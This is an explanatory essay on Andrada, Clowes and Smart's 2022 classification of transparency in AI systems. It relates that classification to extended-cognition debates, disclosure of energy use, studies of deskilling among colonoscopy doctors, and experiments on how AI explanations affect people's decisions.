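# Andrada, Clowes and Smart on the varieties of transparency in AI systems

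## Two debates about transparent technology, up to 2020

*Varieties of Transparency* is a 2022 paper about what people mean when they ask for transparent artificial intelligence. Gloria Andrada and Robert Clowes, philosophers at the Universidade Nova de Lisboa, wrote it with Paul Smart, a cognitive and computer scientist at the University of Southampton, for the journal *AI & Society*. The word "transparent" has two nearly opposite uses. Outsiders can see into a transparent organisation or algorithm, whereas the user of a transparent tool sees through it to the task, as a reader sees through glasses. Andrada, Clowes and Smart named the first "reflective transparency" and the second "transparency-in-use", classified the varieties of each, and argued that AI systems should offer some of both. Until then, separate groups of scholars had discussed the two ideas with little contact.

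### Tools that go unnoticed

The debate about seeing through tools belongs mostly to the philosophy of mind, and much of it concerns extended cognition, the thesis that some tools outside the body can be parts of a person's thinking rather than just aids to it. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, gave the thesis its standard example. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and goes too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays the same role for him as a stored memory does for Inga, and that role is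 what makes something a belief. They also imagined a twin of Otto who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, and the natural explanation is that he believes something different from Otto, although the two are identical from the skin inward.

A critic can accept every fact in this story and still call the notebook an aid. On that view, which philosophers call embedded cognition, Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and he learns the address by looking it up there. Clark and Chalmers replied that this adds a pointless step to the explanation of nearly everything Otto does. They considered his case clear because he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, can easily get at its contents, and automatically endorses what he finds there. He also consciously endorsed each entry when he wrote it, though they were less sure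 that this mattered.

Nothing on that list requires Otto to use the notebook without noticing it. Clark and Chalmers considered the objection that Otto has to look at a page while Inga's memory simply comes to her. They dismissed it because they thought how retrieval feels should not determine whether something is a belief.

Interest in unnoticed tools came from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that describes experience from the inside. In *Being and Time* (1927), Martin Heidegger observed that a skilled carpenter who is hammering smoothly is aware of the job, not of the hammer as an object. If the hammer breaks, the carpenter notices its weight and size, and it becomes an obstacle. Maurice Merleau-Ponty made a similar point in 1945 about a blind person's cane. A practised user feels the kerb at the cane's tip, rather than feeling the cane press on the palm and working out what lies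 ahead. This is transparency-in-use, which other authors call phenomenal or phenomenological transparency. Some neuroscience supports the idea. Andrada (2020), in *Transparency and the Phenomenology of Extended Cognition*, cites work by Maravita and Iriki, who found changes in how macaques' brains represent the body after the animals learned to use a tool. She adds that how fully a brain can take in a tool is still an open question.

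Interface designers turned the description into a goal. Many came to equate an invisible interface with an efficient one, so they considered it a flaw if users noticed the controls. The philosopher Alva Noë gave the example of a doorknob, saying that if you even notice it, "it's potentially bad design".

Andy Clark applied this tradition to Otto. In *Supersizing the Mind* (2008) he contrasted Otto, who turns to his notebook automatically, with somebody struggling with unfamiliar software, for whom the program is one more problem to solve. He then called the experience of using a tool "no more than a clue" to whether it had become part of the mind. By 2018, writing with Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos, he held that a tool must bypass the user's slow, deliberate attention to extend the mind, because people normally use their memories to inspect other things without inspecting the memories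 themselves. A tool that its user stops to examine is more like a guidebook or a stranger's advice. The requirement of automatic endorsement in the 1998 paper already pointed in this direction, since a person who pauses to check an entry is not endorsing it automatically.

Clark (2015), in *What "extended me" knows*, raised a dilemma about this condition. If a good extension of the mind escapes the user's notice, the user cannot take care over whether to trust it. So the stronger a tool's claim to be part of the mind seems, the less room the user seems to have for skill in judging it. Clark suggested in response that processes below the level of awareness do much of the checking.

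Andrada thought the condition rested on a poor description of skill, borrowed from Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, in whose model learners think about what they do and experts simply do it. Against this she cites the philosopher Barbara Montero, who describes a classical guitarist who plays well while attending to his movements and thinking about them. Attention also doesn't have to feel like effort, since people absorbed in a craft or a video game attend closely without any sense of strain. Otto has to read his notebook, so it would be useless to him if he used it with no conscious attention at all, and a little attention might make him a more careful judge of what he had written.

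Andrada also objects that the demand for tools to disappear from awareness assumes that healthy bodies do, and she doubts that this is true for everyone. She draws on the feminist philosopher Iris Young, who argued that some women in Western industrial societies often experience their own bodies as a burden. She also discusses teenagers who talk through speech-generating devices. Such users communicate 15 to 25 times more slowly than people who speak unaided, and other people seldom wait for them. Kathy Howery, who studied their experience, found that they experience time in conversation differently. Andrada thinks that asking whether the device feels like an ordinary voice misses what using it is like. She suggests looking for other signs that a tool has become part of someone's thinking, such as feelings of familiarity, fluency and ownership, and a wish to protect it.

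These objections seriously weaken the claim that a tool must stay below consciousness altogether, but they are less effective against the milder claim that the user's attention should mostly be on the task. When Otto reads, he attends to the address and perhaps hardly at all to the paper. The speech device is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a defender of the condition can say that a device so hard to ignore is an aid and not a part of the mind. Andrada anticipates this reply and answers that anyone who gives it is judging extended thinking by a standard taken from unaided thinking. The complaint is fair, but the two sides still disagree about which cases count, and later authors took the dispute further.

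### Opening the black box

People who call for transparent AI usually want something very different from a tool that goes unnoticed. Turilli and Floridi (2009) noted this conflict in *The ethics of information transparency*. They wrote that in business ethics and information management, transparency tends to mean that information is visible, while in computer science it more often means that something is invisible to the user, as when a process runs without anyone having to think about it. They judged the two meanings "irreconcilable" and used only the first in their paper.

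Turilli and Floridi wrote about disclosure by organisations and denied that it is good in itself. They called it a "pro-ethical condition", meaning that it can help or harm other principles depending on what an organisation reveals. Safety may depend on telling the public, as when Ford recalled 13 million Firestone tyres in 2001. But privacy restricts what a company may reveal, and partial or false figures, such as those Enron published, do harm. Turilli and Floridi also wanted organisations to disclose how they collected, correlated and interpreted their figures, arguing that outsiders could not judge a set of accounts otherwise. Since software was doing more of that work, an organisation that took transparency seriously would have to disclose how its programs operated.

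Transparency in conventional software is largely a matter of willingness, because programmers write the rules and an expert can read them unless the owner hides the code. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, Walmsley (2020) explains why machine learning made transparency harder. People supply data, and the system works out its own rules for turning inputs into outputs. It revises those rules as more data arrives, and its developers can soon stop understanding how it works. Campaigners and regulators wanted to open this "black box".

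Walmsley's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. Several US states have used its scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica found that African Americans who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white people who did not reoffend to have been labelled higher risk. The program's owner treats the calculation as a trade secret, and some defendants have had no chance to challenge it as they would a human witness. Secrecy makes COMPAS opaque at least as much as complexity does, and the two problems need different remedies. A court could order a company to publish a formula, but a court order can't make the rules a neural network has learned easy to understand.

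European policymakers took up the demand at about this time. In June 2018 the European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked it to draft ethics guidelines, as Smuha (2019) recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group published them in 2019, with transparency as one of seven key requirements. It wanted developers to keep records from which others could trace a decision, and to explain decisions in a way that suits the person asking. It also wanted people to know when they are dealing with an AI system and what the system can and cannot do. Andrada and colleagues complain that the group never defined transparency beyond this, and doubt that such requirements can help much without a definition. The complaint is fair, if a little harsh, since a developer could act on most of these duties without a definition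 but would need one to decide what to do when a duty proves impossible to meet.

Walmsley addressed that difficulty by separating the duties that honesty can satisfy from those it cannot. His "outward transparency" concerns the relations between a system and the people around it. Developers provide it when they are open about their purposes and values, describe the system's abilities without hype, and do not let a chatbot pass for a person. "Functional transparency" concerns the system's inner workings, either in general ("type" transparency) or for a single output ("token" transparency). Suppose COMPAS gives a prisoner a risk score of 80 per cent. The prisoner might ask how the program weighs housing against education for everybody, which is a question of type transparency, or why these answers to its 137 questions produced this score, which is a question of token transparency. The second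 question may be answerable when the first is not, since a few extreme responses might account for one score even if nobody could state the general formula. Much of the literature discusses such questions as explainability, the degree to which people can get reasons for a particular output.

Walmsley thinks functional transparency is difficult or impossible for many machine-learning systems. It is also sometimes unwise, because people can exploit what they learn. For example, applicants who know that a screening program favours certain universities can type "Oxford" into a CV in invisible white text. Walmsley proposes contestability as a substitute, since people can show that a decision was wrong without knowing how the system reached it. They would have a way to challenge an output, a human would review it, and developers might use successful challenges to train the system further.

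That holds when the error is obvious. It is less reassuring to someone who suspects bias in a single decision. Walmsley himself says that such bias is hard to confirm, because the decision's defenders can often find a plausible excuse. Someone who suspects bias therefore needs to know some of the reasons for the decision before they can contest it.

### Wheeler's case against invisible design

The philosopher Michael Wheeler approached the same machines from the other debate in a 2019 paper in *AI & Society*. He noted that people sometimes call a device transparent when its users understand precisely how it functions, and argued that this is independent of transparency-in-use. He called this a "double dissociation", meaning that each property can occur without the other. An engineer may completely understand a broken device, but anyone who tries to use it will still notice it because of the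 fault. Users may also lose awareness of a device that works smoothly, even if its workings are impenetrable. Citing this passage, Andrada and colleagues credit Wheeler with identifying the problem they set out to solve. Wheeler himself set the understanding sense aside and went on to discuss transparency-in-use.

Wheeler assumed without argument that a tool can be part of the mind only while its user sees through it without noticing it. Biofeedback equipment poses a problem for this view because it lets people observe activity in their own brains. If being part of the mind requires going unnoticed, that activity would seem to drop out of the mind while being watched. Wheeler answered that the person still experiences the world through the activity, and that the world they experience happens to include it.

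Wheeler thought that even something as elaborate as an AI system could go unnoticed by its user, and he reasoned from simpler devices. With practice, blind people who wear equipment that turns a camera's images into vibrations on the skin normally stop feeling the vibrations and perceive objects at a distance instead. A wearer of North Sense, a small device fixed to the chest that vibrates when it faces magnetic north, reported that after several weeks he sometimes did not feel it working. This is thin evidence, because he belonged to the company that made the device. Wheeler then imagined a wearable assistant that classifies the situations its owner is in and shows the results on a head-mounted display. A practised owner might act on the information without noticing where it came from.

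But such a system may not classify things as its owner does. Wheeler's evidence is a 2013 experiment by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who took a neural network trained to recognize cars in pictures and made tiny changes to the pixels of the car pictures. The altered pictures looked the same to people, but the network classified them as not cars. Developers can add altered pictures to the training data, but Wheeler suspected that fixing these errors would lead to others elsewhere. He concluded that these networks learn categories that do not match ours. Because the experimenters altered the pictures deliberately, the result does not show how often mismatches would occur in ordinary use, but it does show that a network can agree with people on every familiar case while following different rules.

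The danger arises when that network runs inside the unnoticed assistant. Some mismatches would be obvious, and the owner would catch them in time. Others would be slight, such as a gradual shift in how the owner classifies other people, and might do harm before the owner noticed. The problem is worse if the extended mind thesis is true, because an unnoticed assistant is then at least partway to being part of its owner's mind. Its classifications could count as the owner's own unconscious beliefs, and other people could hold the owner morally responsible for them.

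Wheeler therefore proposed that designers of such smart technology should resist the urge to make it invisible. Given his starting assumption, that also means settling for embedded minds rather than building extended ones. He considered a model from the architect Usman Haque, in which people hold a sort of conversation with an intelligent building and can compare its picture of a space with their own, but he worried that constant dialogue would be too intrusive. He preferred a comparison with music. Muzak, the piped music that American employers once used to even out their workers' energy through the day, was meant to be heard but not listened to. Ordinary music invites listening even when nothing has gone wrong, and Wheeler wanted smart devices to invite attention in the same way. He gave road signs and the spoken directions of a map application as examples. A driver notices them and can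 question them while continuing to drive. He did not object to invisibility in hammers and other simple devices.

The proposal is in tension with Wheeler's answer about biofeedback. If a person can observe brain activity and still experience the world through it, then perhaps a user can notice a device and still see through it, and noticing would not be enough to keep the device out of the mind. The practical advice still holds, since a user who notices a classification can at least compare it with their own judgement, but this only helps if they have one. A driver in a strange city who hears an instruction to turn left can doubt it but, by Wheeler's own double dissociation, may still have no way to find out why the application gave it.

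## The 2022 paper's classification of transparency

Andrada and colleagues submitted their paper in June 2021. *AI & Society* published it online in January 2022 and assigned it to an issue in August 2023, so some citations give the year as 2022 and others as 2023.

Andrada, Clowes and Smart start from what they call "the problem of transparency". People have to attend to a system to see into it, but they have to attend to something else to see through it. The authors also use the phrase for the gap between the two scholarly debates, which a classification can help to close. The conflict over attention arises only when somebody has to examine a tool and use it fluently at the same moment. As Wheeler's double dissociation allows, pianists who know how the hammers inside a piano work don't have to think about them while playing.

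### Seeing into a system

A system has reflective transparency to the extent that people can see into its makeup or effects and so deliberate about them. Andrada, Clowes and Smart divide reflective transparency into information, material and transformational transparency. In a footnote, they also classify both of Walmsley's categories, outward and functional transparency, as reflective.

Information transparency is the disclosure of facts about a system so that people can judge whether it is fair, safe, effective or lawful. Andrada, Clowes and Smart give a system's algorithms and its training data as examples. They give no fixed list, because the relevant facts depend on who is judging and what they are judging. A regulator and a user, for example, may need different facts to judge whether the same system is trustworthy. *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* similarly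 holds that transparency does not require complete information, only that nobody has a problematic advantage in what they know.

In medicine, the choice of which fact to disclose can matter a great deal. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes a randomized trial that used written cases. The language model GPT-4 scored 92 per cent by itself. Doctors with access to it scored 76 per cent and doctors without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer comparing models would care about the first score. A hospital deciding whether to buy access for its doctors needs the other two, and a seller who published only the first would mislead the hospital without stating anything false. GPT-4 is an old model by now, but a hospital considering a newer one would still need to know whether it improves doctors' diagnoses.

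Andrada and colleagues don't think developers are excused when even they cannot explain a neural network's output, though they accept that finding an explanation can be technically very difficult.

Material transparency is the visibility of a system's hardware, energy use, labour and environmental impact. Andrada, Clowes and Smart think people forget these things because software seems to have no physical side. They cite a report by Amnesty International and Afrewatch on child labour in cobalt mines, and a 2019 article in which the journalist Karen Hao reported that training a single AI model could emit as much carbon as five cars do in their lifetimes.

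That figure reflects the technology of its time. Some developers have since published figures for answering a single request. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a blog post quoted by Willison that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity and roughly a third of a millilitre of water. In August, Google reported in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water. The prompt caused emissions equivalent to 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide, after a 44-fold fall in emissions per prompt over twelve months.

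Andrada and colleagues said it was reasonable to ask how much energy a search uses, and these figures partly answer that question. But Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, points out that the companies' figures are hard to compare because they cover different workloads and differ in what they count. Altman's figure is an average and Google's is a median, and a few very demanding requests can raise an average a lot while hardly changing a median. Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* gave Google's disclosure a B-minus, partly because it lacked detail about what a "median query" was. Google's carbon figure also relies on market-based accounting, which credits a company for clean electricity it has contracted to buy. A company's total emissions can't be calculated from a figure for one typical prompt.

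California has tried to get the totals. A state law requires companies that do business there and have revenue above $1 billion to report the emissions from their operations and energy use, including those outside the state, according to Fortune's *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (2026). Before the deadline in November 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published a carbon report, according to Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026). Google and Microsoft already published overall figures, but the energy researcher Eric Masanet told Marketplace that few if any technology companies reported AI separately. Hours before the deadline, a federal appeals court upheld these reports but ruled against more detailed ones due in 2027, which would have covered emissions from suppliers, including those from mining metals and making chips.

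Transformational transparency is the visibility of how using a system changes the user's own brain, body and abilities. Andrada, Clowes and Smart give the example of satellite navigation, citing Alexander Gillett and Richard Heersmink's 2019 work on how heavy use can change people's ability to find their way and the methods they use. Such changes can be good or bad, and ordinary users have no data about them. Some people may notice a lost ability only when the device is missing, which the authors call a "capability echo".

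Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) have since provided a more measurable case in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied 19 experienced doctors who search the bowel for growths, at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marked suspected growths on the screen and was on only some days. The researchers looked only at examinations without it. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

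AI may not have caused the drop in detection. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and they carried out almost twice as many examinations in the second period. Examinations with AI in that period found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which was also below the earlier rate, although that difference could be chance. A busier schedule or a different mix of patients could have lowered both rates. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may have looked helpful in earlier trials partly because the doctors had become worse without it.

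Later evidence is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients at the start and 27.2 per cent at the end, not a significant change. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any loss of skill might fade once people stop using it. But in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a hospital that put the software in half of its examination rooms for three years, and detection in the other rooms did not decline, though the doctors' extra experience could have hidden a small loss.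 Sánchez concludes that research has not established how large or lasting such effects are.

A particular doctor could learn little even from the Polish data. The researchers warned that each doctor had performed too few examinations for a reliable individual comparison. If AI did reduce these doctors' skill, people studying the group could see the loss, but perhaps none of the doctors could.

### Seeing through a system

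Andrada and colleagues define transparency-in-use much as the earlier debate did, by whether a skilled user attends to the task rather than the interface. They treat it as something users achieve through practice, because people who have mastered a tool no longer have to stop to work out how to use it. Good design can make this practice easier, but users still need it.

For devices that convey information, Andrada, Clowes and Smart borrow a distinction from Heersmink. Procedural transparency is how fluently a person can handle the device, and representational transparency is how easily they can interpret what it shows. Someone using a map application may scroll and zoom easily without knowing what the coloured lines mean, or understand the lines but struggle with the controls. A hammer can have only procedural transparency because it displays nothing to interpret. Heersmink called representational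 transparency "informational transparency" in 2015, but Andrada and colleagues changed the name to avoid confusion with information transparency, which concerns disclosure.

An alert that pulls a doctor's attention towards the software reduces the software's transparency-in-use, even if the doctor understands what the alert means. The colonoscopy software draws a box around a suspected growth, which a doctor can take in while still looking at the bowel. Some of the Norwegian doctors found the software's sound signal disturbing. The box did not bother them in the same way, though false alarms could be tiring.

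To explain how users stop noticing a tool, Andrada and colleagues return to Maravita and Iriki's work on the body schema, the brain's map of the body's shape and posture. Andrada had also cited this work in 2020. In the best-known experiments, macaques learned to pull food towards themselves with a rake. Researchers recorded neurons that responded both to touch on the hand and to objects seen near it. After the macaques had used the rake, these neurons also responded to objects near the rake. Many scientists interpret this as the brain representing the tool as part of the body. Andrada and colleagues say that, roughly, the user experiences this change as the tool dropping out of awareness.

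The experiments don't establish that link, since nobody could ask the macaques whether they still noticed the rake. They are also weak evidence about software, because a rake moves with the hand and lengthens its reach, while a program that plans a route or answers a question does neither. A person may become fluent with such a program through different changes, such as learning to read its display at a glance.

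### Transparent to whom

Andrada and colleagues hold that both main kinds of transparency are relations between a system and particular people. "This system is transparent" is therefore incomplete, like "this town is nearby". A spreadsheet that an accountant uses without noticing it is an obstacle to a beginner. Similarly, a company's staff may know its carbon footprint even if the company keeps the figure secret from the public.

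Andrada, Clowes and Smart want ethicists to ask what people can see "in practice" rather than "in principle". Perhaps a mind superior to ours could explain every step of a neural network's calculation. By that standard every AI system would already be fully transparent, yet someone refused a loan would be no better off. Transparency-in-use always depends on what actual users have learned to do, so it has no "in principle" version in their account.

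Both kinds of transparency also come in degrees, though the authors offer no way to measure them. Researchers could estimate transparency-in-use by recording how often users look away from their task to deal with the controls. A total score for reflective transparency would be harder to interpret. If one person knows a model's energy use but nothing about its training data, and another knows the reverse, the system is not clearly more transparent to either of them. Comparisons make more sense for a single fact and a single purpose, which fits what the authors write about disclosure.

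### Whether changes in the user belong in the scheme

Transformational transparency is hard to group with information and material transparency because it concerns the user. A developer could publish its code, training data and energy bills without revealing anything about what happens to its users' abilities. Budzyń and colleagues compared records of what doctors had found, and did not need to look inside the detection software.

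A believer in extended cognition could reply that the user and the tool form one system, so examining the user is a way of examining that system. Andrada and colleagues can't rely on this reply, since they decline to take a side on that thesis. They have a better reply in their own definition, which covers a system's effects as well as its makeup, because a change in the user is an effect. Excluding such changes because they happen outside the machine would also mean excluding environmental damage, which is a central part of material transparency.

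The category therefore belongs in the classification, but the reason for including it suggests a better way to divide the subject. Algorithms, training data and hardware are parts of a system, while carbon emissions and lost skills are things it causes. The boundary between information and material transparency is also blurred. Andrada, Clowes and Smart define the first as disclosure of information about an AI system, and Google's energy figures fit that definition. They argue that some material matters "may strictly have nothing to do with information", but people can deliberate about a distant cobalt mine only once somebody has told them about it. The three kinds work better as a list of subjects to ask about than as separate forms of transparency.

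Who can provide transparency also depends on whether it concerns a system's makeup or its effects. A company can usually disclose its training data or measure its electricity use, and a law can require it to. Finding out how a neural network works may take research, but the developer has the network to study. No company can disclose whether its product weakens people's skills until someone has tested those people without it, preferably also before they started using it. The Polish centres had suitable records because they routinely documented the findings of each examination. Few people have a comparable record of how well they could find their way around a city before they owned a phone.

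## The 2022 paper's argument about users' agency

Andrada and colleagues think that how much of each kind of transparency a designer should provide depends on the goal. They choose the goal of supporting human agency, meaning people's exercise of their capacity to do things. They accept that a different goal, such as helping people judge whether a system deserves trust, might call for a different mix.

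### Acting and reflecting

The argument starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between basic agency, the capacity to act, and strong agency, the capacity to reflect on one's actions, evaluate and regulate them, and organise them into projects over time. Someone who cycles to work exercises basic agency. They also exercise strong agency if they decide to cycle all year to get fit, check in March whether it is working and change the plan. With technology, basic agency means being able to get something done with a tool, and strong agency means being able to think about and change how one uses it. In a footnote, Andrada and colleagues say they do not claim the distinction is correct. They suspect the two forms of agency are more intertwined than it suggests, and use it only because it helps clarify their analysis.

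Andrada, Clowes and Smart then match each form of agency with a kind of transparency. Transparency-in-use supports basic agency, because people can act fluently only when a tool leaves their attention free. A writer who keeps struggling with a word processor, for example, may lose a thought before writing it down. Reflective transparency supports strong agency, because people who can see how a system works, or what it does to them, can question it and perhaps redesign it. People who want to act and also to reflect on their actions have reason to want both kinds of transparency.

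But each kind of transparency can hinder the other form of agency, and a table in the paper sets out all four relations. Basic agency requires transparency-in-use, because people need it to use a tool fluidly. Its effect on strong agency is mixed, because it can form a basis for regulating technology but sometimes interferes with using technology reflectively. Strong agency requires reflective transparency, because people need it to deliberate about algorithmic systems and change how they deal with them. Too much reflective transparency, or the wrong sort at the wrong time, can inhibit basic agency. Andrada and colleagues don't explain how transparency-in-use helps people regulate technology, but they may mean that people can't adjust a system unless they can work its settings.

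"Required" is too strong for basic agency. Someone who struggles with an unfamiliar ticket machine for five minutes and gets a ticket has still acted, just not fluently. The claim about strong agency is safer, but only because the definition of reflective transparency is so broad. A woman might close her social media account because she notices that she feels worse after using it. She knows nothing about the algorithm, but noticing one of the system's effects counts as reflective transparency. Her case is a good reason to study and publicise such effects, but not much of a reason to publish the algorithm.

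In the prose around their table, Andrada and colleagues describe four types of system, which are distinct from the table's four cells. One type has some of both kinds of transparency, though they think a system probably cannot have a high degree of both at once. Another is easy to use but hard to see into. A third is awkward to use but open to inspection, as they suspect some industrial decision-support systems are. The last is poor in both respects. It may still do something useful, but people will find it hard to control, especially when it goes wrong. The same program can also be one type for its engineers and another for its users.

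### Google Maps and Facebook

Google Maps is the paper's example of a system that can offer both kinds of transparency. A driver who knows the destination but not the way needs directions that don't demand much attention. Andrada and colleagues think that a program which obtrusively announced every change in route or road conditions would probably be very dangerous. But a driver still needs to hear about a closed road and, as Wheeler pointed out, can take in a spoken direction while driving. At other times the same person may want to know why the program recommends one route, judge how well it performs, or change how it selects routes. The program can offer tools for this while the user is planning a journey, when the extra information isn't dangerous.

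Facebook is their example of a system that is easy to use but hard to see into. They discuss the algorithm, once called EdgeRank, that decides which posts appear in a user's feed. People can keep up with their friends without thinking about the algorithm, which is practically invisible to them. Users can find out little about why they see one post and not another, and can do little to change the selection.

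Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 25 of them did not know an algorithm filtered their feed. The researchers then showed participants what it had left out. Participants were most upset about missing posts from close friends and family, and they had often assumed that their friends had chosen to exclude them. The hidden algorithm had therefore affected what some people believed about their friendships, as well as what they read. The study ran from April to November 2013, according to the website Social Science Space, and its sample is too small and old to estimate how many people are unaware of the filtering now.

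The European Union's Digital Services Act has since given users some of the transparency that Facebook lacked. It requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to state in their terms and conditions the main parameters that determine what they recommend, and any options users have for changing those parameters. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, the automated analysis of people's personal data. These rules do not require a company to show users the algorithm or let them reweight it. The description of the parameters provides reflective transparency, but users can choose the unprofiled feed without understanding the ranking.

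### The recommendation

Andrada, Clowes and Smart recommend that pervasively used AI systems offer some of both kinds of transparency, at least if the aim is to promote human agency. They worry most about personalised systems that are easy to use but hard to see into, because users who rely on them may become biased in ways they cannot detect. Wheeler had the same worry and wanted smart devices to draw users' attention. Andrada and colleagues are more willing to let a device go unnoticed, provided users can inspect and customise it at other times.

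They also conclude that some reflective opacity is acceptable, citing their earlier wayfinding examples. Those examples support a narrower conclusion. A driver at speed has no use for an on-screen explanation, which is a reason to hide it during the drive but not to withhold it altogether. A company would need a different argument to justify keeping its routing method secret, such as that people could exploit it.

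Andrada and colleagues end by briefly suggesting that highly opaque systems, which tend to limit users' choices, lead towards the control problem, which is the question of how to keep AI compatible with human interests. In a footnote, they describe this problem as a matter of people collectively gaining control over a superintelligent AI. The connection is loose, because settings for a news feed give individuals more control over what they see but would not help anybody restrain a superintelligent system. If seeing into such a system would help, its developers and regulators most need to do so, but the paper's examples are nearly all about ordinary users.

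### When people look, and what they can do about it

In the Maps example, the two kinds of transparency conflict only in timing, since someone can examine a route at breakfast and ignore the software while driving on the motorway. The table's warning about reflective transparency "at the wrong time" already suggests this.

Timing is harder to use as a solution for a feed, because few people plan their scrolling the way drivers often plan a journey before they set off. A platform can put its explanations and options on a settings page, but most of the people Eslami and colleagues interviewed would have had no reason to visit it, because they did not know there was anything to change.

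Fetching an explanation takes effort, even when people know it is available. In *Less or More*, Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025) asked 44 people to watch videos filmed from a wearer's point of view and respond to an AI assistant's suggestions on a simulated smartwatch. With explanations, people took longer to accept or dismiss a suggestion but rated their understanding of the AI higher. In one version, the explanation appeared automatically only when the AI was unsure, and otherwise stayed behind a button. Thirty participants disliked the extra effort this involved. One said that stopping to read an explanation would not be helpful while driving. The researchers did not measure whether explanations led people to accept the right suggestions, so the study doesn't show whether the explanations were worth the extra time and effort.

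A more serious difficulty is that people can see into a system without being able to change what it does. Andrada and colleagues call a system highly reflectively transparent if it lets users supervise it, intervene and customise the information behind its actions. That goes beyond their definition, which concerns seeing into a system and deliberating about it. Users can have either insight or control without the other. A driver who ticks a box to avoid motorways controls the route without learning how the program calculates it. A Facebook user could read a complete account of the ranking formula and have no way to change it.

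Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, discuss AI in public services, such as systems that decide on benefits or issue parking fines. They cite the 2022 paper for its distinction between seeing into a system and seeing through it. They call transparency "meaningful" when it meets three separate conditions, which are that an organisation can technically produce it, that it connects with the lives of the people affected, and that it supports the possibility of action. People might act by correcting their data, contesting a decision, choosing another service or damaging an organisation's reputation. A council's clear account of how it calculates housing benefit would fall short, even if tenants cared about it, if it gave them no way to bring about change.

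Whether disclosure supports action also depends on who receives it. Murray-Rust and colleagues give the example of freedom of information requests, which let citizens ask public bodies for documents. Many individuals find the process and the results baffling, but a committed group can use the same requests to investigate something that matters to them.

This account improves on the 2022 paper's because it recognizes that a disclosure can be honest and comprehensible but useless. The claim that reflective transparency supports control is partly true by definition if control is part of what reflective transparency means. If the term means only being able to see into a system, the claim needs a further premise, that people can act on what they see. Andrada and colleagues half acknowledge this when they write that access to a system's mechanisms gives people the "potential" to redesign it. Their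 recommendation still holds, but designers who follow it should provide the means to change a system as well as information about it.

Designers also can't rely on users to report whether they have control. When Eslami and colleagues followed up with participants two to six months later, they found that learning about the algorithm had led people to use Facebook more actively and feel more in control of the site overall. The researchers had shown them the filtering but given them no new way to control it. Some of the gain may have been real, if people learned to use existing options. But Adenuga (2024) notes in *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency* that earlier research found illusory control can increase satisfaction much as real control does. Adenuga thinks such illusions may be useful when little is at stake, but argues that explanations must be actionable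 to support agency.

### Experiments on explanations and pauses

Andrada and colleagues report no experiments, so they cannot show how much reflective transparency slows people down or improves their judgement. Later researchers have partly tested these effects, mostly by giving people explanations of single outputs.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, recruited 320 people. Half used a few facts about a person to judge whether their income was above a threshold, and half judged whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After 20 judgements each, the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. People who saw neutral explanations followed the AI significantly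 more often than people who saw none, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

Only the extremely persuasive explanations clearly slowed people's responses. However, the explanations appeared word by word and the researchers started the clock after the last word, so they did not count the time people spent reading as the text appeared. Ordinary explanations probably also took extra time that the experiment did not measure.

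These results are evidence against the idea that explanations make people think harder. They are weaker evidence against reflective transparency, because a language model can write a plausible reason for a prediction that does not describe how it arrived at the prediction. The participants may therefore have received an argument without learning anything about how the system worked.

Explanations did help in another experiment. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the reasoning test for entry to American law schools. Those who saw a language model's explanations got 72.5 per cent right, against 48.5 per cent for those who saw only its predictions. The model alone scored 60 per cent. Explanations may have helped here because a reader can check an argument about a logic question step by step, which is hardly possible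 with a claim about a stranger's income. This fits five studies with 731 participants, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem unaided. Even with the LSAT questions, people recovered from fewer than half of the model's mistakes.

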